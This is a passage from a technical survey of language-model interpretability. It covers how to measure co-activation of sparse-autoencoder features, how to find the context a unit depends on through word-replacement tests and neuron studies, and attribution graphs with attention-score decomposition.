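Two units that are each active in only one sentence, the same one, get the highest possible score on lift, phi and Jaccard, so an analyst who uses any of these should also require a minimum number of sentences in which both units are active. Jaccard also scores pairs of common units too high. It gives the two independent units 0.82, far above the 0.125 for A and B, which are associated.

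Pairs that are active together less often than chance, such as the river and finance features, are easy to miss. Mutual information is positive for the pair in the second row, but it doesn't show whether the units are active together more or less often than chance. Phi shows this, but at these frequencies it can't go below −0.05, so an analyst who keeps only pairs with a phi above 0.1 or below −0.1 would discard even two units that are never active in the same sentence.

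Li and colleagues also tried three other measures. The Dice score, 2c/(a + b), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides c by the smaller of a and b. If one unit is active in 9,000 sentences and an unrelated one in 500, both will be active in about 450, for an overlap of 0.9. Simple matching is the share of sentences in which the two units are both active or both inactive. A and B score 0.93, but they would score 0.91 even if they were independent, because most units are inactive in most sentences.

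### Long sentences and common units

Sentence length can create an association between unrelated units. Suppose two units are each active at a random 1% of tokens, independently of each other. Each has about a 10% chance of being active at least once in a sentence of 10 tokens and a 39% chance in one of 50. If half of 10,000 sentences have 10 tokens and half have 50, each unit is active in about 2,450 sentences. If we ignored sentence length, we would expect both to be active in about 600 sentences by chance. The actual number would be about 830, a lift of nearly 1.4, because both units are more likely to be active in the long sentences. Comparing only sentences of similar length removes most of this effect.

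Very common units cause a different problem because they co-occur with almost everything. Clarke and colleagues found that a few features were active on a very large number of tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the special token that marks the beginning of a text also produced so much co-activation that they had to exclude special tokens from the count. However, discarding all common units may remove some that handle general grammatical functions needed in every sentence.

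### When the topic explains the pair

A lift of 5 can arise because A and B are both active in sentences about the same topic, even if they have no closer relationship. For example, A might be a feature for ovens and B a feature for lengths of time, in a set of 10,000 sentences of which 1,000 are about cooking.

| Sentences | Total | With A | With B | Expected with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1,000 | 300 | 320 | 96 |
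| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 180 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 500 | 98 |

The last column assumes that A and B are independent within each group. This gives 30% × 32% × 1,000 = 96 joint sentences in the cooking group and 100 × 180/9,000 = 2 in the other. The total of 98 is almost the same as the actual 100, so the lift falls from 5 to 1.02. The topic accounts for 78 of the 80 joint sentences beyond the number expected by chance in the whole set. A and B are both often active in cooking sentences, and there is little sign of any other connection between them.

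The analyst should also compare the two groups separately, since the totals can match by accident. If 60 of the 100 joint sentences were about cooking and 40 were not, the lift would be 0.6 for the cooking sentences and 20 for the others. That would suggest a real connection outside cooking that doesn't show up in the total.

The topic labels used to group sentences shouldn't come from A or B, or the comparison becomes circular. Groups that are too narrow can hide a relationship the analyst wanted to find. For example, A and B might both be active in every sentence about how long a dish stays in the oven, which leaves no variation to measure. Sentences from the same document share more than a topic, so it is safer to take only one or a few from each document.

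### From pairs to networks

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and some will score highly by chance, so the analyst needs to correct for the number of comparisons. To summarise the pairs that remain, researchers usually build a network in which each unit is a node and an edge joins each high-scoring pair.

The simplest groups are connected components, which are sets of units linked by some path of edges. These tend to form chains. If an oven feature is linked to a heat feature, the heat feature to a weather feature, and the weather feature to a sailing feature, then the oven and sailing features end up in one group even if they are never active in the same sentence. Raising the cutoff for an edge breaks such chains but leaves more units without a group. Another method, spectral clustering, divides the network where its connections are weakest. It puts every unit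 in a group, and the analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance.

Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to group about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B by co-occurrence. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block. When they divided the features into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they used three groups, the English group split into features for short messages and dialogue and features for long scientific papers.

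Features that occur together also have similar directions in the model's activation space. Of the five measures of co-occurrence, phi gave the closest match to these directions, though all five found the group for code and mathematics. On one test, the match was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled groups. With so many features, even a modest match can be that far from chance, so the figure is better evidence that the link is real than that it is strong.

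These groups are too coarse for relating units within a sentence. Li and colleagues interpreted them by checking which kinds of document activated each one most, and the groups are essentially topics or genres. In the cooking example, this method would probably put A and B together because of the confound that splitting by topic removes.

Clarke and colleagues used the narrowest window, counting two features as co-occurring only if both were active at the same token. They linked pairs whose Jaccard similarity was above a cutoff, and raised the cutoff until no group of linked features had more than 200 members. Most features were left on their own, but a small share formed groups whose members occurred together more often than chance.

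In one group from Gemma-2-2B, the features responded to "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The features for "some of" and "all of" were both active at "most of", and their relative strength varied with the quantity expressed. The "some of" feature was stronger for "many of", and the "all of" feature was stronger for "almost all of". Another group, in GPT-2 Small, had one feature for each day of the week plus an eighth that looked like a duplicate of the one for Tuesday. The researchers saw that the eighth feature marked days written without a space in front only after comparing it with the others.

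A third group responded to uses of "how". Several of its features were active at once in cases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. As with Pythia's features for the politician and the bill, their co-activation seems to reflect the two possible readings.

The groups also depended on the size of the dictionary. When Clarke and colleagues compared autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 49,152 features, co-activation became rarer and the groups smaller as the dictionary grew. Features in larger dictionaries are more specific, and they are active less often and more independently. Two analysts studying the same sentences in the same model could therefore find different groups if they used different autoencoders.

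### Sets of features in 2026

Bolik and colleagues compared 30,000 snippets of text by how much their sets of active features overlapped, and looked at which snippets were closest to each other. One cluster consisted largely of passages about political conferences and summits. Feature overlap can therefore find texts on similar subjects, but it was no better than comparing the model's raw activations at recovering human categories such as birds.

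Their experiment with adjectives shows how unstable these sets can be. Adding compatible adjectives to a noun typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active at the noun. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model, and most of these had fallen to around zero rather than to strongly negative values. A yes/no count treats a small drop below the threshold the same as a complete disappearance, so it could miss a connection between "shovel" and "garden" in some sentences because "yellow" was added before "shovel". Checking several layers, or recording the strength of each activation, would make such misses less likely.

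*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that vary together continuously, forming a single geometric object. It compares them to place cells in the brain, each of which fires in one region of space, so that the pattern across many cells encodes the animal's location. Such a group represents one quantity, such as an amount between "some" and "all", so it would be a mistake to read each edge in it as a relationship between two concepts.

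*PolySAE* (2026) raises the problem of how features combine. If a model represents "Starbucks" with a feature for stars and one for coffee, the same two features will be active in a sentence about drinking coffee under the stars, so counting the sentences in which both are active doesn't by itself distinguish the company from a coincidental pairing. The paper addresses the problem with an autoencoder whose decoder includes explicit terms for interactions between features.

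### Components from a handful of prompts

These studies found groups of units without changing the model, so they don't show whether the groups affect its output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They also needed far less text, because they measured co-activation across the tokens of a single prompt.

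Most of their work used Gemma 2 2B, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features for each layer. A typical prompt listed the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". In each layer, the team kept every feature that was among the five strongest at one or more tokens. For each pair of features from neighbouring layers, they calculated the correlation between the two features' values across the prompt's tokens, and joined the pair with an edge if the correlation was above 0.9.

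For example, a feature with values of 0, 0, 3 and 6 at four tokens correlates perfectly with a feature in the next layer with values of 0, 0, 4 and 8 at the same tokens. An edge therefore means that two features rise and fall at the same tokens. The team removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text and treated each remaining connected component as a candidate for a concept or relation.

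Each component was judged by setting it to zero and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. Setting the China component to zero changed the model's top answer from Beijing, at 97%, to Madrid, at 39%, followed by other capitals. The model still answered with a capital, but no longer China's. When the capital component was set to zero instead, the top answers were "the" and "China".

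Automatic labels wouldn't have been enough to find these components. None of the features in the components for Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features labeled as being about Scotland.

Deng and colleagues studied three kinds of task: naming the capital, currency and language of 10 countries; translating 11 words into three languages; and changing eight verbs in five ways, such as giving a synonym or the past tense. To test whether the components worked outside the original prompts, they asked the model direct questions, such as "What is the capital city of China?" They set the component for the concept or relation in the question to zero and amplified a different one. Replacing China with Nigeria, for instance, succeeded if the model answered Abuja.

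| Component replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The combined test is the most interesting for sentences. The team asked about China's currency but replaced the component for China with one for Nigeria, and the component for currency with one for language. The model then gave "English" a probability of 96%, so the two components worked together even though they had been identified from different sets of prompts. On a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, the three success rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

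The method worked much less well on verbs. Steering the model towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked when the team changed only the relation. The team suggests that attention heads may represent these relations better than groups of features do. Ablating the verb components also damaged unrelated answers, cutting accuracy from 100% to 73% on country facts and to 64% on translation. Ablating the country components did much less damage to unrelated answers, leaving accuracy at 100% on verb changes and 93% on translation.

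Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all those for individual words and verbs, and some ran through nearly every layer. Relation components were concentrated in later layers, and most of those for country facts and languages covered only the last quarter to half of the model. It isn't surprising that features for a country appear in the first layer, since the country's name is in the prompt. But the word "capital" is also in the prompt, so this doesn't explain why the relation components start later.

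The reported success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the amplification strength that gave the highest rate. When the strength doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, success at replacing countries fell from 96% to 54%. The team also selected and combined components by hand, with different rules for different tasks.

Amplifying a whole component worked better than amplifying its most influential single feature, which achieved 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts. This comparison favours the component, because changing many features is a bigger intervention than changing one. A better control would amplify as many individually influential features as the component contains, chosen without regard to co-activation. If amplifying the component still worked better, that would be stronger evidence that co-activation identifies features that belong together.

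### Sentences or reusable parts?

Deng and colleagues' components look like reusable concepts and relations, which is likely given their procedure. They defined the China component as the features shared by the China components from all prompts about China, and the capital component as those shared across countries. This excludes anything specific to one sentence, which is useful for finding parts that work in many sentences, but a description of one sentence would also have to record how its parts fit together.

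Like the question about Dallas, the country questions don't test this, because each contains only one country and one relation. "Nigeria lent money to China" contains two countries, and a list with Nigeria, China and lending would describe a loan from China to Nigeria equally well.

Their measure also can't link words at different positions. In "The dog chased the cat", the dog feature's values are 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the cat feature's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Their correlation is −0.25, so the measure would not join the two features even if they came from neighbouring layers. Counting by sentence joins them but, like most pooling rules, ignores word order, so "The cat chased the dog" gives the same result.

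An analyst could keep some of the order by counting sentences in which A comes before B separately from those in which B comes before A. This would distinguish the two sentences about the dog and the cat. But it would group "The cat was chased by the dog" with "The cat chased the dog", although the dog does the chasing in the first. Ordered counts therefore can't replace a direct test of whether the model records the roles.

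## Finding the context that makes a unit fire

Counting shows which units are active in the same sentences, but not which words made them active. To find those words, a researcher has to change the words before a token and see whether the unit's activation at that token changes.

### Changing one word at a time

A useful first check is whether the surrounding words matter at all. EleutherAI, a research group that published tools for labelling features in July 2024, tested this by placing a token that activates a feature among 19 random tokens. If the feature is still active in nearly all of these texts, it responds to the token alone. Such features made up a substantial share of those in GPT-2's early layers.

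If scrambling turns the unit off, the researcher can then look for the words its activation depends on. Suppose a finance feature has the value 6.0 at "bank" in "She put the cheque with her account details and walked to the bank". The researcher keeps "bank" and replaces each earlier word in turn. Replacing a word is usually safer than deleting it, because a deletion shifts the positions of other words and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. It also helps to try several replacements, because the activation may stay high if the new word is also financial, as when "invoice" replaces "cheque".

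Replacing one word at a time can miss a feature's dependence on context when either of two cue words is enough to activate it. Suppose the activation is 5.9 when "letter" replaces "cheque", 5.8 when "travel" replaces "account", and close to 6.0 for every other single-word replacement. With both replacements, the sentence becomes "She put the letter with her travel details and walked to the bank", and the activation falls to 0.4.

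Softmax alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that, before a head's weights are scaled to sum to 1, two cue words have a weight of 49 each and all other words have a combined weight of 2. The cue words then get 98% of the attention. If a neutral word with almost no weight replaces one cue word, the remaining cue word gets 49/51, or 96%. As long as both cue words supply the same information, the head's output barely changes.

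### Testing words in pairs

The table compares this pattern with two others that match its activation before any replacement and after both replacements. The last column is the interaction, calculated as for "late" and "party".

| How the words matter | Original | "Cheque" replaced | "Account" replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.4 | −5.3 |
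| Their effects add up | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the two single replacements account for only 0.3 of the total drop of 5.6. In the third row, their effects add up to 11.1, almost twice the total drop.

Trying every pair is manageable for this sentence, because the 12 words before "bank" form only 66 pairs, but a context of 500 tokens has 124,750. A faster approach is to remove words from the beginning of the text until the unit stops firing. In this sentence, the activation would still be high for "account details and walked to the bank" and would collapse once "account" was removed.

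Shortening the text from the beginning gives the shortest ending that is enough to activate the feature, but it doesn't find every cue, since removing "cheque" had little effect. To find the others, the researcher should go back to the full sentence and replace "account". The activation is still 5.8, so an earlier word must also be able to activate the feature. When this version is shortened from the beginning, the activation collapses once "cheque" is removed. With two interchangeable cues in 500 tokens, the whole search takes at most about a thousand runs. Shortening also changes every word's position, so it is best to confirm the cues by replacing them in the full text.

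### Neurons that detect a language

Some units depend on the whole passage more than on any particular word. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) tested for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, looking for neurons that could be used to identify each property. To find neurons for a language, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained classifiers to recognise the language from one neuron's average at a time. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could also have a high average on French passages, so the team then examined the activations token by token.

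Researchers have found neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go, and for US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the model with 1 billion parameters was active at "return" only in Go code. Comparing the neuron's activity at "return" across languages is much like running a replacement test on natural text, where the token stays the same and everything around it changes.

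Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed it on other text. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons may supply much of the same information. The labels also have exceptions, since many of the code neurons do not fire inside code comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in text that isn't French.

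Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that follow the "both are needed" pattern. Three neurons in one early layer were active on "social security" but mostly inactive when only one of the words was present. Each also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. These phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

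### A relation that holds only in German

In the smallest Pythia model, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, traced what a German neuron does for later parts of the network. It works in four steps:

1. The German neuron, which is in the fourth of the model's six layers, becomes active on German text.
2. It adds its output vector to the residual stream at each of those tokens.
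3. Later neurons read the stream, which now contains information about both the latest tokens and the language.
4. If the tokens begin a common German sequence and the German neuron is active, these later neurons raise the probability of the token that completes it.

A simple later unit shows how the third and fourth steps could work. Suppose it gets an input of 3 from the start of a German sequence and 2 from the German neuron, and outputs only the part of the total above 4. It outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Ablating the German neuron changes nothing in an English sentence that contains the same tokens, because the neuron is already off. It also changes nothing in a German sentence without the sequence, because the later unit outputs 0 either way. Ablation therefore affects the later unit only where the sequence occurs in German, and its average effect over all text would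 be close to zero.

Co-activation would also be a poor guide to whether the later unit depends on the German neuron. If the German neuron is active in 1,000 of 10,000 sentences and the later unit is active in 10 of those and no others, their Jaccard score is 0.01. Their lift is 10, but any unit active only in German sentences would have the same lift, even if it didn't depend on the German neuron.

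To test the real neuron, Quirke and colleagues ablated it by fixing it at the average value it takes on English text, which raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10%. They then tested 189 three-token sequences, each placed after 20 random common German tokens so that the preceding words gave no other clue. On these sequences, the ablation more than doubled the loss.

They also measured the neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output separately. For the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held all the later layers at their normal values. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone but gave the later layers the values from a run in which it was ablated. The neuron directly raised the scores of common German words, but it affected the 189 sequences mainly through later layers. The team chose the sequences for their large indirect effects, so the result shows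 that such dependences exist but not how common they are. The sequences also don't correspond to single later neurons, so the simple later unit described above would in practice be a combination of several.

The German neuron and the model's ability to complete the sequences both appeared early in training, at about the same time, but ablating the neuron at first barely affected the completions. The completions gradually came to depend on the neuron, though they did not become much more accurate. The team speculates that this dependence makes sequence detectors less likely to fire on unrelated text. At some point in training, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English well, but most soon lost this ability and few had much effect on the loss. A unit can therefore track its context accurately even if the model makes little use of the unit.

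### Finding context neurons from the weights

All these tests require running the model on a lot of text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson mostly avoids this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small by working out how attention there combines the surrounding words. The weight that a head gives to token i is approximately

pᵢcᵢ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …)

Here p is the weight each position would get if all the tokens were the same, and c is an adjustment for the particular token. The denominator complicates the analysis because it depends on every token, so changing one word changes the weights of all the others. In the "cheque" and "account" example, replacing one word lowered the denominator from 100 to about 51 and nearly doubled the other's weight.

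Some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, largely regardless of what those tokens are. Their denominators are fairly stable because each is an average of many small terms. Suppose the adjustments vary independently, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, the denominator's standard deviation is about 35% of its average, but with 100 tokens it is only 5%. When the denominator is this stable, each word's contribution hardly depends on the other words, so the head's output is roughly a weighted sum of these contributions, which makes it a linear summary of the surrounding text.

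Gibson identified six heads of this kind and estimated their denominators from a single "calibration text" with a typical share of common words such as "the" and "of". With the denominators fixed, the model's weights determine how much each word in the vocabulary contributes to each neuron's input. He selected neurons that received large contributions from at least 20 words. One neuron gets positive contributions from "favour", "centre" and "Britain" and negative ones from "favor", "center" and "Texas", so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

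He then compared the estimates with the six heads' real contributions on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the estimates typically left about 14% of the variance unexplained. They were less accurate for text with an unusual share of common words. For example, the estimates for a neuron that responds to religious text were consistently too low on the Bible. A calibration text from the same domain could help.

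Because the contributions add up, the cues that reach a neuron's input through these heads can be found by replacing one word at a time, without testing pairs. But the summary contains little about word order beyond how far away each word is. The calculation also doesn't extend easily to models such as Llama and Gemma, which encode position differently.

### Tracing an activation to its sources

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces two methods that also work in later layers. Both use transcoders, the trained stand-ins for MLP layers described earlier. The first, WeightLens, looks for features that don't need context. It uses the weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, then runs each token through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the feature. This produced labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and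 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features don't necessarily depend on context, since the method may have missed the right token.

The second method, CircuitLens, examines what produced a feature's activation at a particular token. For each earlier position and attention head, it calculates

contribution = attention weight × match

where the match is how strongly the information from that position points in the direction the feature detects. An attention weight of 0.4 and a match of 5 give a contribution of 2. CircuitLens keeps only unusually large contributions and hides all the other words before a language model writes a label.

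For "cheque" and "account", CircuitLens would credit both words, because each gets almost half of the attention. This is an advantage over replacing one word at a time. But it wouldn't show whether either word is enough or both are needed, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. A position's contribution may also come from words elsewhere, because earlier layers may already have moved their information to that position, as with the commas in the stories about John and Mark.

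CircuitLens then lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each of a feature's activations, and clusters the examples by how much their lists overlap. Tigges and colleagues used a similar method to find the modes of neurons. The average feature had 1.05 clusters in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B and 4.5 in layer 7.

The results include several patterns that are hard to see from activations alone:

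- A feature in layer 12 was active on various people and things with no obvious connection. The contributing words were earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature marks references to something already mentioned.
- A feature in layer 21 was active at "on" and at certain verbs. Its main effect was on what came next, where it helped to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".
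- Another feature in layer 21 often fired on words such as "and", "our" and "the" in medical text. It helped the model to name a body part, for example "knee" after "flexion in".

The next table shows the published scores for CircuitLens and an activation-only method, averaged over ten layers of Gemma. Clarity is high if new text written from a feature's label activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing text that fits the label than on other text. Purity is high if the feature's strong activations are mostly on text that fits the label.

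| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

On the same text, CircuitLens produced labels that were clearly better by the first measure and slightly better by the third. With about a hundredth of the text, it matched the other method only on clarity, though the smaller run also sampled its examples differently. Clarity improved most in the first layer, from 0.49 to 0.82, where few features depend on context. In layer 12, which had the most context-dependent features, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.27. The average gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the method explains dependence on context. None of the labels predicted a feature's effect on the model's output well, and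 no average score exceeded 0.07 in any layer.

### What short labels leave out

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. In a common test of labels, another model uses the label to predict the feature's activations. The broad label may score well on this test even though it wrongly predicts activity at every "stop", because random text contains few examples of the word without "don't" or "won't".

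Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. In one extreme case from Gurnee and colleagues, a neuron responded to many unrelated phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on the same piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". EleutherAI got better labels by sampling from the full range of activations. Even so, when a language model wrote new text from the labels, the text failed to activate the feature for a significant fraction of them. One possible reason is that those labels left out a necessary part of the context.

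Short excerpts make such omissions more likely, because the labeller can't mention a cue that the excerpt leaves out. CircuitLens has this problem too, because Golimblevskaia and colleagues split their text into single sentences. If a feature depends on a name in the previous sentence, no method could find that connection in their data.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other limit, that most methods give each unit only one label. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens on which a unit's average activation is in the top 1%. It sorts them into five clusters by similarity of meaning, and a language model labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. To score a label, the team had a model write ten texts about the concept. The score is the chance that one of these activates the unit more strongly than a random text does.

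| Units | Earlier single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The paper emphasises the last column, but choosing the best of five labels gives PRISM an advantage. With only ten texts per label, meaningless labels would score about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five would average about 0.6. The neuron results are above this, so PRISM does seem to find at least one good label for many neurons. Its average label is better than an earlier single label only on GPT-2 XL, by 0.01. The results for features are weak, which may be partly because the scoring formula counts ties as failures and a sparse feature can be zero on both texts.

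Giving a unit several labels also doesn't show what it depends on. PRISM groups excerpts by what they are about, so "don't stop" and "won't stop" could easily end up in the same cluster. Only a replacement test would show whether the feature needs the word before "stop". PRISM also ranks excerpts by average activation, which makes such dependencies harder to find because it favours passages where a neuron is active throughout over those where it fires once, after a particular cue.

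## Tracing influence across tokens, sentences and turns

Replacing words shows which parts of a text a unit depends on, but not the route by which they affect it. In the sentence about the cheque and the bank, "account" might affect the finance feature directly, or by activating another feature at "details". An attribution graph estimates these routes for one input. The first such graphs connected units at single tokens, and later ones connected whole turns of a conversation.

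### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build an attribution graph in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at each token.
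3. They add an error term at each token and layer to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling steps at their values for this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

The error terms make the rebuilt model's output exactly match the original's on the prompt being studied. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

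A node in the graph is usually one feature at one token. The input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens are also nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit change in the source, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

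Suppose a cheque feature has an activation of 4 at "cheque", and each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the input of the finance feature at "bank". The edge weight between them is then 2.4. If a feature at "account" contributes 2.7, a feature at "walked" contributes −0.3 and an error term contributes 1.2, the finance feature's input is 6.0. The incoming edges always add up to the input. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where the 1.2 came from.

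### Pruning and error nodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The cheque feature then supplies 2.4/6.6, or 36%, of the finance feature's input. If the finance feature supplies half of the output's input, this path has a strength of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With A for the table of rescaled edges and I for the identity matrix, one calculation covers paths of every length:

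A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers then remove the nodes with the least influence. The table shows the result for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness here means the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter for the output. Removed nodes count as errors. (Arora and colleagues use the same word for a different measure.)

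| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

So a graph small enough to read leaves out a substantial part of the computation. The researchers usually group similar features by hand to simplify it further. Sometimes error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

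Researchers can use a graph to predict the effect of changing a feature, which they can't do with most of the measurements in the previous two sections. The team compared the estimated influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the rebuilt model and the original pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

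The graph also normally shows only active features. If a river feature pushes the finance feature to zero at "bank", the graph has no finance node and so can't show the suppression. The team found such a case by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Features for known people suppressed a group of "can't answer" features, which became visible only with the unknown name. Drawing graphs for matched pairs of sentences, such as ones containing "river bank" and "savings bank", and examining every feature active in at least one of them can help reveal this kind of suppression.

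### What fixed attention leaves out

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to the prediction. This is correct but explains little, because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "loved".

The graph leaves this out because its calculation treats attention weights as constants. Suppose a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.7 and collects a value of 4 from it, for a contribution of 2.8. A researcher then weakens a feature at that token, which lowers the value to 3. With frozen attention, the predicted contribution is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. But if the feature also made the head attend to the token, the weight might fall to 0.2, and the real contribution would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

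Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. Their perturbation experiments also kept attention fixed, so they tested the edges but not the effect of this omission. The omission is serious for relationships within a sentence. If a head at "chased" collects information from "dog", the interesting question may be why it attended to "dog".

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

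Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group at Anthropic, published a remedy in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their method relies on an attention score being a dot product of two vectors, each a linear function of the activation at one token. If a sparse autoencoder describes both activations as sums of features, the score can be expanded into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at one token with a feature at the other.

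Suppose two features are active at the token that is attending, with activations a₁ and a₂, and two at the token it might attend to, with activations b₁ and b₂. Then

score = a₁b₁m₁₁ + a₁b₂m₁₂ + a₂b₁m₂₁ + a₂b₂m₂₂

Each m is a fixed number for one head and one pair of features. It is the dot product of the query that the first feature's direction would produce and the key that the second's would produce, with the usual scaling.

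One of the team's prompts mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku predicts "Sue" next. The next table shows how an attention head at the second "Mary" might score "Sue". The features come from the paper, but the numbers are invented.

| Feature at "Mary" (query) | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" (key), activation 2 | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (key), activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
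| "Mary", activation 3 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |

The score of 5 comes from two separate matches, one based on the repeated word and one on the kind of name. The team saw the same pattern in the real model, where the other two combinations contributed little. A full decomposition also has terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

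If the only other available token has a score of 2, softmax gives "Sue" 95% of the attention. Removing the "token after Mary" feature lowers the score for "Sue" to 2 and its share to 50%. But if the other token also had a score of 5, "Sue" would get only 50% from the start, even though the entries in its table would be the same. The decomposition explains one token's score, but the attention that token receives depends on the scores of all the tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this, and still have to look for important competing tokens by hand.

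The number of feature pairs is another practical problem. If two tokens each have 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs to rank in a single head for those two tokens alone.

The team also needed to know which heads were worth examining. The number of possible routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. They therefore replaced the transcoders with an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge joins neighbouring layers and passes through at most one head, which let them calculate each head's share of an edge. However, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only for inputs very close to the one they studied.

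### Why the model looks back

For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the method filled in both missing steps. At "Sally", a query feature for first names matched a key feature for titles that come before names, which let information about "Aunt" reach "Sally". At the second "Aunt", heads had queries for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from the keys at "Sally", in the 3–10% of heads that contributed most, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The team probably had to change so many heads because others compensated. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

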